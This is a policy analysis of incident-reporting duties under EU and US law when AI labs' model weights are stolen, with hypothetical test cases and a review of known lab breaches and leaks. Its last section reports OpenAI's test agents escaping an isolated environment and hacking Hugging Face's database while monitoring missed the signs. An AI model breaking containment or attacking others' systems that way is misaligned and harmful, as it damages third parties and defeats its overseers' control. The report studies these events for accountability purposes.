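The public can't make the same comparison. Under Article 78, the Commission and national authorities must keep confidential the information they obtain, including trade secrets. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to deal with systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires anyone to publish an incident report, or even an anonymized count like the ones due in California and New York. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but,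 as Hennis pointed out, didn't disclose when the report was filed or which article applied.

The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little more willing to report doubtful cases, although it doesn't stop the AI Office from investigating what they report.

### Who has signed, and what happens to those who haven't

OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, signed early. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

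A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55. It can show compliance another way, though Soder and Prović expect the AI Office to examine it more closely. It must report "without undue delay" rather than within five days, and it hasn't promised to track near misses or describe its Security Goal. If thieves copy its weights and hurt nobody, only the Act's definition matters, and the company has a good argument for not reporting the theft.

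Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act, and a company that misses a deadline in the Code hasn't automatically broken the Act. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine companies that give false or incomplete answers to its formal requests for information.

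Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, interview staff, obtain access to models and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. The EU has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

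For thefts of weights, the Commission's power to ask questions may matter more than the fines. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their security practices in response. It could ask every large developer whether anyone has stolen its weights. A company that knew of a theft would then have to disclose it or risk a fine for a false answer, whether or not the theft counted as a "serious incident", but one that hadn't noticed the theft could truthfully answer no. An open letter that Uuk summarised complained that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to develop ways of verifying them.

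Insiders can also alert the AI Office through an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its developer. The public has a complaints tool too, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes breaches of Article 55. The people most likely to know about a theft are employees in the United States, whom the EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't protect, according to Soder and Prović.

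### The five test cases

In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and uses them quietly, the Act probably requires no report. On the broad reading of the Code, a signatory that detects the theft should report it within five days. On the narrow reading, it would probably still have to update its Model Report. If it never detects the theft, it can't do either.

An employee who takes the weights to a competitor (Case B) raises the same dispute, and also the question of whether someone with permission to use the weights is an "unauthorised actor". He should count as one, because he had no permission to take them. A lost market isn't damaged property in any ordinary sense, though the commercial loss could be enormous, which makes the argument about harm to property more tempting here than in Case A. Because every Security Goal must cover insiders, the theft would count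 against the company's claims even if he was unusually clever.

When the weights appear online, as in Case C, the Act still requires no report until the leak leads to one of the listed harms. Under the broad reading of the Code, the company again has five days to report. The Code's security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available for download. Read literally, this means one company's leak could release its rivals from their promises to protect models less capable than the leaked one. The Code's drafters can't have intended that, and a purposive reading would avoid it.

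Case D, in which somebody uses stolen weights to injure people, is a serious incident under the Act if anyone dies or is seriously injured. The thief's working copy is plainly an AI system, and the word "indirectly" makes it harder for the company to blame the criminals who used the weights. A signatory has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious injuries, but because the incident also involves exfiltration, the five-day deadline should apply even on the narrow reading. If the attackers combined the stolen model with other AI systems, proving its role would be harder. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident.

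The intruder in Case E reads the staff's internal forum but never reaches the weights. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a report. A cybersecurity breach can count as serious under the Code even if no weights are stolen, but only if the company's model helped cause it, and here the model played no part. If the posts revealed how the company guards its weights, though, a signatory might have to update its Model Report, and the AI Office could learn of an intrusion that neither American state would hear about.

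## Do other breach laws cover stolen model weights?

Older laws on data breaches and cybersecurity may require a company to report a theft of model weights even if it has hurt nobody, although none mentions weights specifically. A US securities rule is the most useful to outsiders because it requires listed companies to disclose important breaches publicly. It now applies to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, but not yet to OpenAI. An EU cybersecurity directive probably covers thefts from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps from other developers. A broad US rule on critical infrastructure would probably cover every large American developer, but it was still awaiting White House approval in mid-November 2026.

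### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a security failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data, even by accident. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles, a company must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible, and can send missing details later. It doesn't have to notify anyone if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must tell the people affected only if the risk is high. The authorities don't normally publish these notices.

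A model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training text, and regulators have disagreed about whether that makes its weights personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter view that December. It said regulators should judge each model separately, and treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

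Under the Board's approach, a company whose weights were stolen might have to notify the authority, because a thief who had removed the safeguards could search the model for private details. The company would answer that spies and rivals want the model's abilities rather than personal information, so the theft puts nobody's privacy at much risk. That would probably excuse it from notifying in most cases, though less easily if the weights were online, where anyone could search them.

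California's breach law is narrower. It applies when an unauthorized person acquires unencrypted data from a specific list, such as a name with a Social Security number, or a username with its password. Under a 2024 amendment to the state's general privacy law, an AI system that can output personal information can count as containing it, but the breach law has its own definition, which a weight file would almost never meet. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to notify the Californians affected. If a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send a sample notice to the Attorney General, who posts these notices online. By contrast, the state keeps a company's report confidential when the theft of its model weights has led to a death.

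These laws could still expose part of a theft. An intruder on the way to the weights may pass through systems that hold staff passwords or users' chats, and the company would have to report the loss of that data. Under the GDPR, the authority can also examine whether the company's security was good enough, whoever the attacker was. But the notice must describe only the breach of personal data, not the theft of the weights, so the theft of a frontier model could be officially recorded as the loss of a few hundred employees' login details.

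An intruder who only reads the staff forum (Case E) might trigger the GDPR more easily than one who copies the weights, because posts by named employees are plainly personal data. Whether the company has to notify depends on what the employees wrote.

### The US rule for listed companies

Companies listed in the United States announce major events on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has covered "material" cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact.

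The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes a company's information systems or the information on them. Copying the weights easily meets that definition. It is harder to tell whether the theft is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

If the weights of a leading model appeared online, as in Case C, the incident would almost certainly be material, because other companies could sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. A theft by a competitor's recruit (Case B) would probably be material too, at least if the competitor could use the weights without getting caught.

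Case A is harder. A foreign intelligence service that runs the model in secret takes no customers from the company, which may be about to replace the model anyway. But investors might care a great deal about tighter regulation, customers no longer trusting the company with their secrets, and lawsuits if the stolen model hurts people. When the SEC adopted the rule, it listed harm to a company's reputation or competitiveness as examples of material impact, so a company can't just check whether revenue has fallen. Investors would be much less likely to care about an intruder reading a staff forum, unless the posts gave away important research.

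The company makes this judgement itself and must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. But the four days don't start until it has decided, so a long investigation can postpone the filing.

The Attorney General can delay disclosure further on national security grounds, according to the anonymous guide *sec cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. The rule allows up to 30 days at first, another 30 if the danger continues, and 60 more in extraordinary circumstances. After that, the SEC would have to grant any more time. A theft by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate for delay, since officials may want to watch the thieves before revealing that they know about them. Even so, the SEC rule requires eventual publication by default, which neither California's AI law nor the EU's does.

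A company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would interfere with its response. A filing might therefore reveal that somebody stole the weights and how seriously the company takes the loss, but not which control failed. If the filing also described the attacker, that would be enough to test Anthropic's claim to be well protected against most attackers.

#### What a listing changes

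Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) called its public stock offering the biggest ever. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, had gone public in June. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company have been listed for years.

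OpenAI is the main exception. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had moved the expected listing into the first half of that year. Until OpenAI becomes subject to securities reporting, Item 1.05 does not require it to disclose a material theft publicly. Microsoft hosts some of OpenAI's models, and a theft from its data centres might count as an incident on its own systems. Microsoft would then have to decide whether the theft mattered to its own shareholders, who own a much larger and more varied business.

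A listing also requires Anthropic to make new security claims to investors, who can sue over them. Its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors, warns that states or insiders could gain unauthorized access to information about its models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also mentions warnings that outsiders might take jobs under false identities and that others might pressure employees to hand over data. These warnings are too general for a breach to contradict, but they could be misleading if Anthropic had already known of such a theft when it wrote them. A later section covers the penalties for misleading investors. Every year, a listed company must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and whether past incidents have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

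#### Whether the rule will last

In May 2025 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that public filings interfere with confidential reporting and police work, and that ransomware gangs use the rule to pressure victims. The SEC's file, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), includes submissions from the National Association of Manufacturers and from a group of consumer and privacy organisations. The associations cited their petition again in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), sent in April 2026.

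Their complaint has some merit for stolen weights, because a thief could learn from an early filing that the company has detected him. The Attorney General can delay disclosure in the gravest cases, but the company has only a few days to persuade the government to do so.

SEC chair Paul Atkins wants to cut disclosure generally and encourage more companies to list. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a proposal that would give all newly listed companies at least five years of lighter duties, which could include Anthropic despite its size. The law firm's examples of relief concern executive pay and audits of financial controls, not breach reports. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still lists the SEC filing among duties that would continue alongside the new rule on critical infrastructure.

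### The EU's cybersecurity laws

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and digital infrastructure. After a significant incident, they must send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These requirements apply whether or not the incident involved personal data.

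AI development isn't one of the listed sectors, but cloud computing is, so the directive covers Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its preamble counts software sold as an online service as cloud computing, so it may also cover OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a Commission regulation from October 2024, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets.

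An unreleased weight file that a company guards carefully is almost certainly a trade secret. NIS2 therefore comes closer than the other laws to a clear duty to report a silent theft. It doesn't require that anyone was hurt or that the company knows whether the thief finished copying. An intruder reading the staff forum might also be reportable if engineers had discussed trade secrets there.

The regulation lists stolen trade secrets separately, so interruptions are very likely not the only incidents that count. That weakens one objection a cloud company could raise, that the directive concerns incidents affecting its services and copying a file interrupts nothing. OpenAI or Anthropic could argue more strongly that selling access to a model isn't cloud computing in the directive's sense.

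NIS2 applies to companies through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Incident reports are normally confidential, but an authority may inform the public when necessary to prevent or handle an incident.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would rarely require a developer to report stolen weights. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to give an early warning if attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or if a severe incident affects the product's security. A chatbot's phone app is such a product, and the Act can extend to the servers that make the app work, but copying the weights doesn't usually make the app less safe for its users.

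The Act might apply to the lab's software supplier rather than the lab. If a thief got in through a flaw in commercial software that the lab used, the supplier would have to report the flaw once it learned of the attack. The authorities might then learn how the thief got in but not what he took.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but companies have no duties under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts a final rule into effect. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The agency missed another target in September before sending the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still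 there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027.

CISA's proposal from April 2024 covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology and the defence industry, unless they count as small businesses. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). The large AI developers would almost certainly be among them. But industry groups and members of Congress have complained that the proposal covers too many companies, and CISA may have narrowed it.

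Under the proposal, a company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. A substantial loss of confidentiality qualifies, so the theft of a frontier model's weights should qualify on the day the company discovers it, whereas California and New York require a report only after an injury.

CIRCIA would also give the government more information about a theft. The statute requires companies to report, where applicable, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place. An official could compare those answers with the developer's published framework, a comparison that California's short form doesn't allow. CISA can also subpoena companies it suspects of not reporting.

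But the statute exempts the reports from public records requests, and the public would get only anonymized findings. Regulators also generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only through a CIRCIA report. If Anthropic told CISA that a control described in its framework had failed, California's Attorney General would usually need to learn of the failure some other way before suing over it.

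A company can already report a theft to CISA voluntarily. CISA introduced a more detailed form for this on 9 November 2026, with questions about hacking techniques and insider threats.

### Defence contracts

A standard clause in US defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified government information and to report cyber incidents to the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) within 72 hours of discovering them. The department keeps the reports confidential.

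The duty to report depends mainly on which system the intruder reaches. If the weights are on a system that also handles protected defence information, the company must report an intrusion there even if the intruder takes only the weights. If the company keeps its government work on separate systems, the clause usually doesn't cover a theft from its research systems.

The clause doesn't always cover companies that work for the department, either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", a type of deal in which the usual procurement clauses apply only if the parties include them.

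### The test cases under every law

The table shows whether a company would have to report each test case, assuming it detects the intrusion and the law applies to it. The CIRCIA row follows the 2024 proposal. "Disputed" means the answer depends on whether the EU Code's five-day deadline creates a separate duty to report.

| Law | A: foreign spies | B: employee to competitor | C: weights online | D: people injured | E: staff forum | Who sees the report |
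|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes | No | State; public gets anonymized summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No | No | Yes | No | State; public gets anonymized summaries |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is serious | No | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No | AI Office |
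| GDPR | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Data protection authority; people at high risk |
| California's breach law | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | People affected; public if more than 500 |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Arguable | Probably | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Unlikely | Public |
| NIS2 | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Possibly | National authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | EU and national cybersecurity bodies; affected users |
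| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Possibly | CISA; public gets anonymized findings |
| Defence-contract clause | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Unlikely | Department of War |

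## Which intrusions at AI labs are known?

At least nine intrusions, leaks and exposures at AI developers have become public since 2022. Journalists, security researchers and the leakers themselves revealed most of them. Weights got out in three cases, but none of those models would be large enough to fall under today's frontier-AI laws. No public account shows an outsider copying a frontier model's weights from the developer's own servers. The most informative case is still the breach of OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023, partly because OpenAI decided not to make it public.

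### OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, relying on two people who spoke anonymously. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the article in full.

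Executives told staff about the incident at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also took the hacker for a private individual and knew of nothing linking him to another country's government. They therefore saw no danger to national security and did not report the breach to the FBI or other law enforcement.

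The first reason resembles the logic of general breach law, which mostly concerns other people's data. OpenAI disclosed an incident much sooner when it affected customers. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of about 1 percent of paying subscribers. OpenAI published an explanation within four days. The public learned of the forum intrusion from a newspaper, at least fifteen months after it happened.

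The second reason, that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, is weaker. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out who the hacker was, because investigators can demand records from internet providers and compare a break-in with others they have seen. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI gave up the most obvious way to check its belief. A private hacker can also sell stolen information to a government.

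#### The memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to the Times, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

Aschenbrenner told the story differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders. In it he described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to protect its weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign governments. He said a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, and human resources gave him an official warning and told him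 it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. It told employees he had leaked information. He said this referred to a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. But he said OpenAI also told him it would have given him only a warning if it had not already warned him over the memo.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his descriptions of OpenAI's security and of this incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

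If Bourgeois was right about the dates, the forum breach can't be the incident Aschenbrenner described to Patel, which happened weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. The Times assumed he meant the forum breach, but according to a footnote in Patel's transcript, a link in an earlier version pointed to the wrong incident. The footnote doesn't identify the right one. OpenAI may therefore have had a second serious incident, in the second half of 2023 or later, that nobody has described in public. The evidence is thin because it comes from one former employee with a grievance, who may also have a lower bar for calling an incident "major" than the company did.

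#### What OpenAI was claiming at the time

OpenAI's best-known promises about security came after the breach. In July 2023 it joined other AI companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. OpenAI cited the commitments that autumn in a post about risks from frontier models. Madry, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for catastrophic risks, mentioned "investing significantly in security and safety research" in a statement to the US Senate as one way of meeting the commitments. OpenAI (2025) was still describing its "significant investments" in cybersecurity two years after the breach.

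A theft can hardly contradict claims like these, because a company can spend heavily on security and still be robbed. The same is true of the defence Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, gave the Times, that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

OpenAI was somewhat more specific in 2024. In May, its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures to complement existing controls. In June, its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* gave some high-level details of how the company protects the supercomputers on which it trains its models. The forum breach can't show that either description was false, since the hacker reportedly never reached those machines. We don't know whether he tried to cross the barrier between the forum and the models, so we can't conclude that it worked.

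Both posts appeared while the breach was still secret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI warned in May 2024 that malicious hackers were already targeting AI models. By then, a hacker had already gained some access to OpenAI.

The breach supports one of Aschenbrenner's concerns, that algorithmic secrets were at risk as well as weights, because the forum held details of how OpenAI designed its technology. If a private individual could take those details, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. A rival with enough hardware might use them to train a comparable model without stealing any weights, but the White House commitment covered only the weights.

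OpenAI also said, in a statement to Jackson (2024) for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". It did not say publicly what the issue was, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix worked or whether the same weakness existed elsewhere in the company.

On 22 July 2024 five senators cited the Times article in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked how OpenAI prevents "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property, and whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity (U.S. Senate (2024)). According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, assured the senators that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols", which, again, could be true even after almost any breach.

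In fairness to OpenAI, even people who worried about AI saw less danger in a stolen model back then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else obtained it. Less than two years later, Anthropic restricted a model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding ways to hack software.

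### Weights that got out

The clearest case of an outsider stealing weights happened at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022 someone broke into its code repositories, and a package containing its software and image models soon circulated online. NovelAI acknowledged the breach the next day, and had little choice because anyone could download and inspect the files.

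The weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked in March 2023 without a break-in. Meta had announced the models on 24 February and was sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended the process and kept sharing the models with researchers. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to criticise how it had released the models.

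The leak is poor evidence about Meta's computer security, because the company had deliberately sent copies to many people outside its control and only one of them had to pass the files on. It is much better evidence about licence agreements, which could not prevent a leak once somebody was willing to break one anonymously.

Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and others noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had watermarked with a hidden mark to help identify the source of a leak. Mensch didn't seem very upset, and left a comment on the download page suggesting that the uploader consider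 crediting Mistral.

Neither leak would require a report today, even if it had injured someone, because the models are too small. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/180 of the threshold in California and New York and 1/18 of the EU's. Miqu was about the same size as the largest LLaMA.

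If a current frontier model leaked in the same way, it would be Case C, for which neither state requires a report.

### Intrusions through suppliers

In November 2025 a hacker stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI paid to analyse how people used its website for developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the hacker got in with a phishing text message designed to trick an employee, and Mixpanel detected the breach on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date of discovery as 9 November. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

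The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, payment details or chats. OpenAI said, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". It stopped using Mixpanel and announced security reviews of its other suppliers.

OpenAI's notice is far more informative than anything it has published about the forum. It gives dates, lists what was stolen and what was safe, and includes advice for the people affected. OpenAI first described those people as users of its API, the service through which developers build on its models. It corrected this on 19 December, adding that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected. OpenAI said it had notified everyone affected at the same time, so the error was in the public notice.

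Names and email addresses help an attacker write convincing messages, as OpenAI warned its customers, and the hackers had used such a message to get into Mixpanel. The incident is not evidence of how OpenAI guards its weights.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

The more serious supplier incident involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and offered it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day it was announced (PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*).

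One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. That gave the group credentials, but they still had to find Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* specifies that they guessed the model's web address.

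The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models (The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the supplier's environment (TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*).

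This may be the contractor episode from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The month and the route match, though Anthropic mentions contractors rather than a chat group. If it is the same episode, Anthropic acted quickly on the outside tip but hadn't noticed the group on its own during about two weeks of regular use.

The group sent requests to Anthropic's model and received answers, but did not have its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut them off, and its safeguards stayed in place while they had access. The episode doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim to be well protected against most attackers who try to steal weights. Its decision to limit Mythos to trusted users looks much worse, because that limit failed on the first day against people who apparently just wanted to play with the model.

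David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He added that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. He could be right, but he offered no evidence of this. The group had a member with valid credentials, so the episode shows that outsiders could use Mythos with an insider's help. A foreign intelligence service would first need to recruit someone with credentials or steal their login, which is well within its abilities.

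California and New York would not require a report, because nobody touched the weights and nobody was hurt. The EU's Code probably wouldn't either, because the model was the intruders' target and didn't help cause the breach.

### Doors left open

Sometimes a company exposes its own systems, and it isn't clear whether anyone hostile noticed. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

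An xAI employee published a secret key on GitHub. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 May 2025 that anyone who found the key could have used dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked keys, had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The incident resembles the Mythos incident, except that nobody has shown that an outsider used the key.

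Anthropic left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the model's launch, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He recalled that this led his magazine to be the first to report that the model existed.

Of the three incidents, the xAI exposure is the most damaging to the company's reputation for security, because xAI left the key working for two months after a specific warning. The delay shows a problem with how xAI handles warnings, beyond the initial mistake of publishing a key, which anyone could make.

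### The incidents compared

The table covers intrusions, leaks and exposures that affected developers' own models, systems or customers. It leaves out employee thefts described in court records and intrusions by the labs' own AI agents against others. One such intrusion was the takeover of a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The last column shows how the laws of California and New York and the EU's AI Act and Code would apply to the reported facts.

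| Incident | Date | Disclosure lag | Who revealed it | Weights reached? | Would a frontier-AI law require a report today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI break-in | October 2022 | About a day | The leaked files; then the company | Yes | No; model too small |
| OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | 15 to 18 months | New York Times, from two anonymous sources | Reportedly not | No |
| LLaMA leak | March 2023 | None | Anonymous poster | Yes, through an approved recipient | No; models too small |
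| Mistral's "miqu" | January 2024 | None; 3 days to confirmation | Anonymous poster | Yes, through a customer's employee | No; model too small |
| DeepSeek database | January 2025 | Unknown | Wiz | No sign of it | No |
| xAI key | By March 2025 | About 2 months | Security researchers and Brian Krebs | No, but private models were usable | No |
| OpenAI data at Mixpanel | November 2025 | 18 days from detection | OpenAI | No | No |
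| Anthropic's exposed database | Before April 2026 | Unknown | Fortune | No sign of it | No |
| Mythos Preview access | April 2026 | 14 days | Bloomberg | No, but the model was usable | No in the US; unlikely in the EU |

The Mixpanel case is the only one in which the developer was the first to tell the public, and it is also the one in which hackers took customers' personal data. The entries in the last column are nearly all the same. If the present laws had applied since 2022, they would probably not have led to a report on any of these nine incidents.

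The table can't show how often anyone steals weights. It contains no example of Case A, in which a foreign intelligence service silently copies them, and it would contain none even if such thefts happened every year. Each incident became public because somebody posted the files, talked to a journalist, found an unsecured system, or had to warn customers, and a competent spy would avoid prompting any of these. An intrusion can stay secret even if the company detects it. The forum breach is in the table only because two people spoke to the Times, and Aschenbrenner may have been describing a second incident, which the table doesn't include.

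Readers also can't use the table to rank the companies by security. OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice and Google DeepMind doesn't appear at all, but Google DeepMind may have better security, attract less interest from journalists, or have employees who talk less.

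## How did reporting work in the 2026 AI agent incidents?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running its own programs. These were the first serious incidents after the reporting rules in California and the EU took effect, but the public learned little as a result of those rules. Hugging Face, outside researchers and journalists exposed most of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents. California's law did not require a report of the worst attack, and the only publicly known filings went to the EU's AI Office.

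The labs were the source of these intrusions rather than the victims, and the public accounts don't allege that anyone copied a model's weights. The incidents mainly test the companies' claims about containing and monitoring their own models. They are still relevant to weight security because a lab also relies on its monitoring to detect someone stealing weights.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

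In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one it called "even more capable". According to City & State PA (2026), the test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's production database. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and told the public the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI published quickly once it knew, but it took a week after the attack ended to find out.

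OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. California's Attorney General emphasises this in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. He also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

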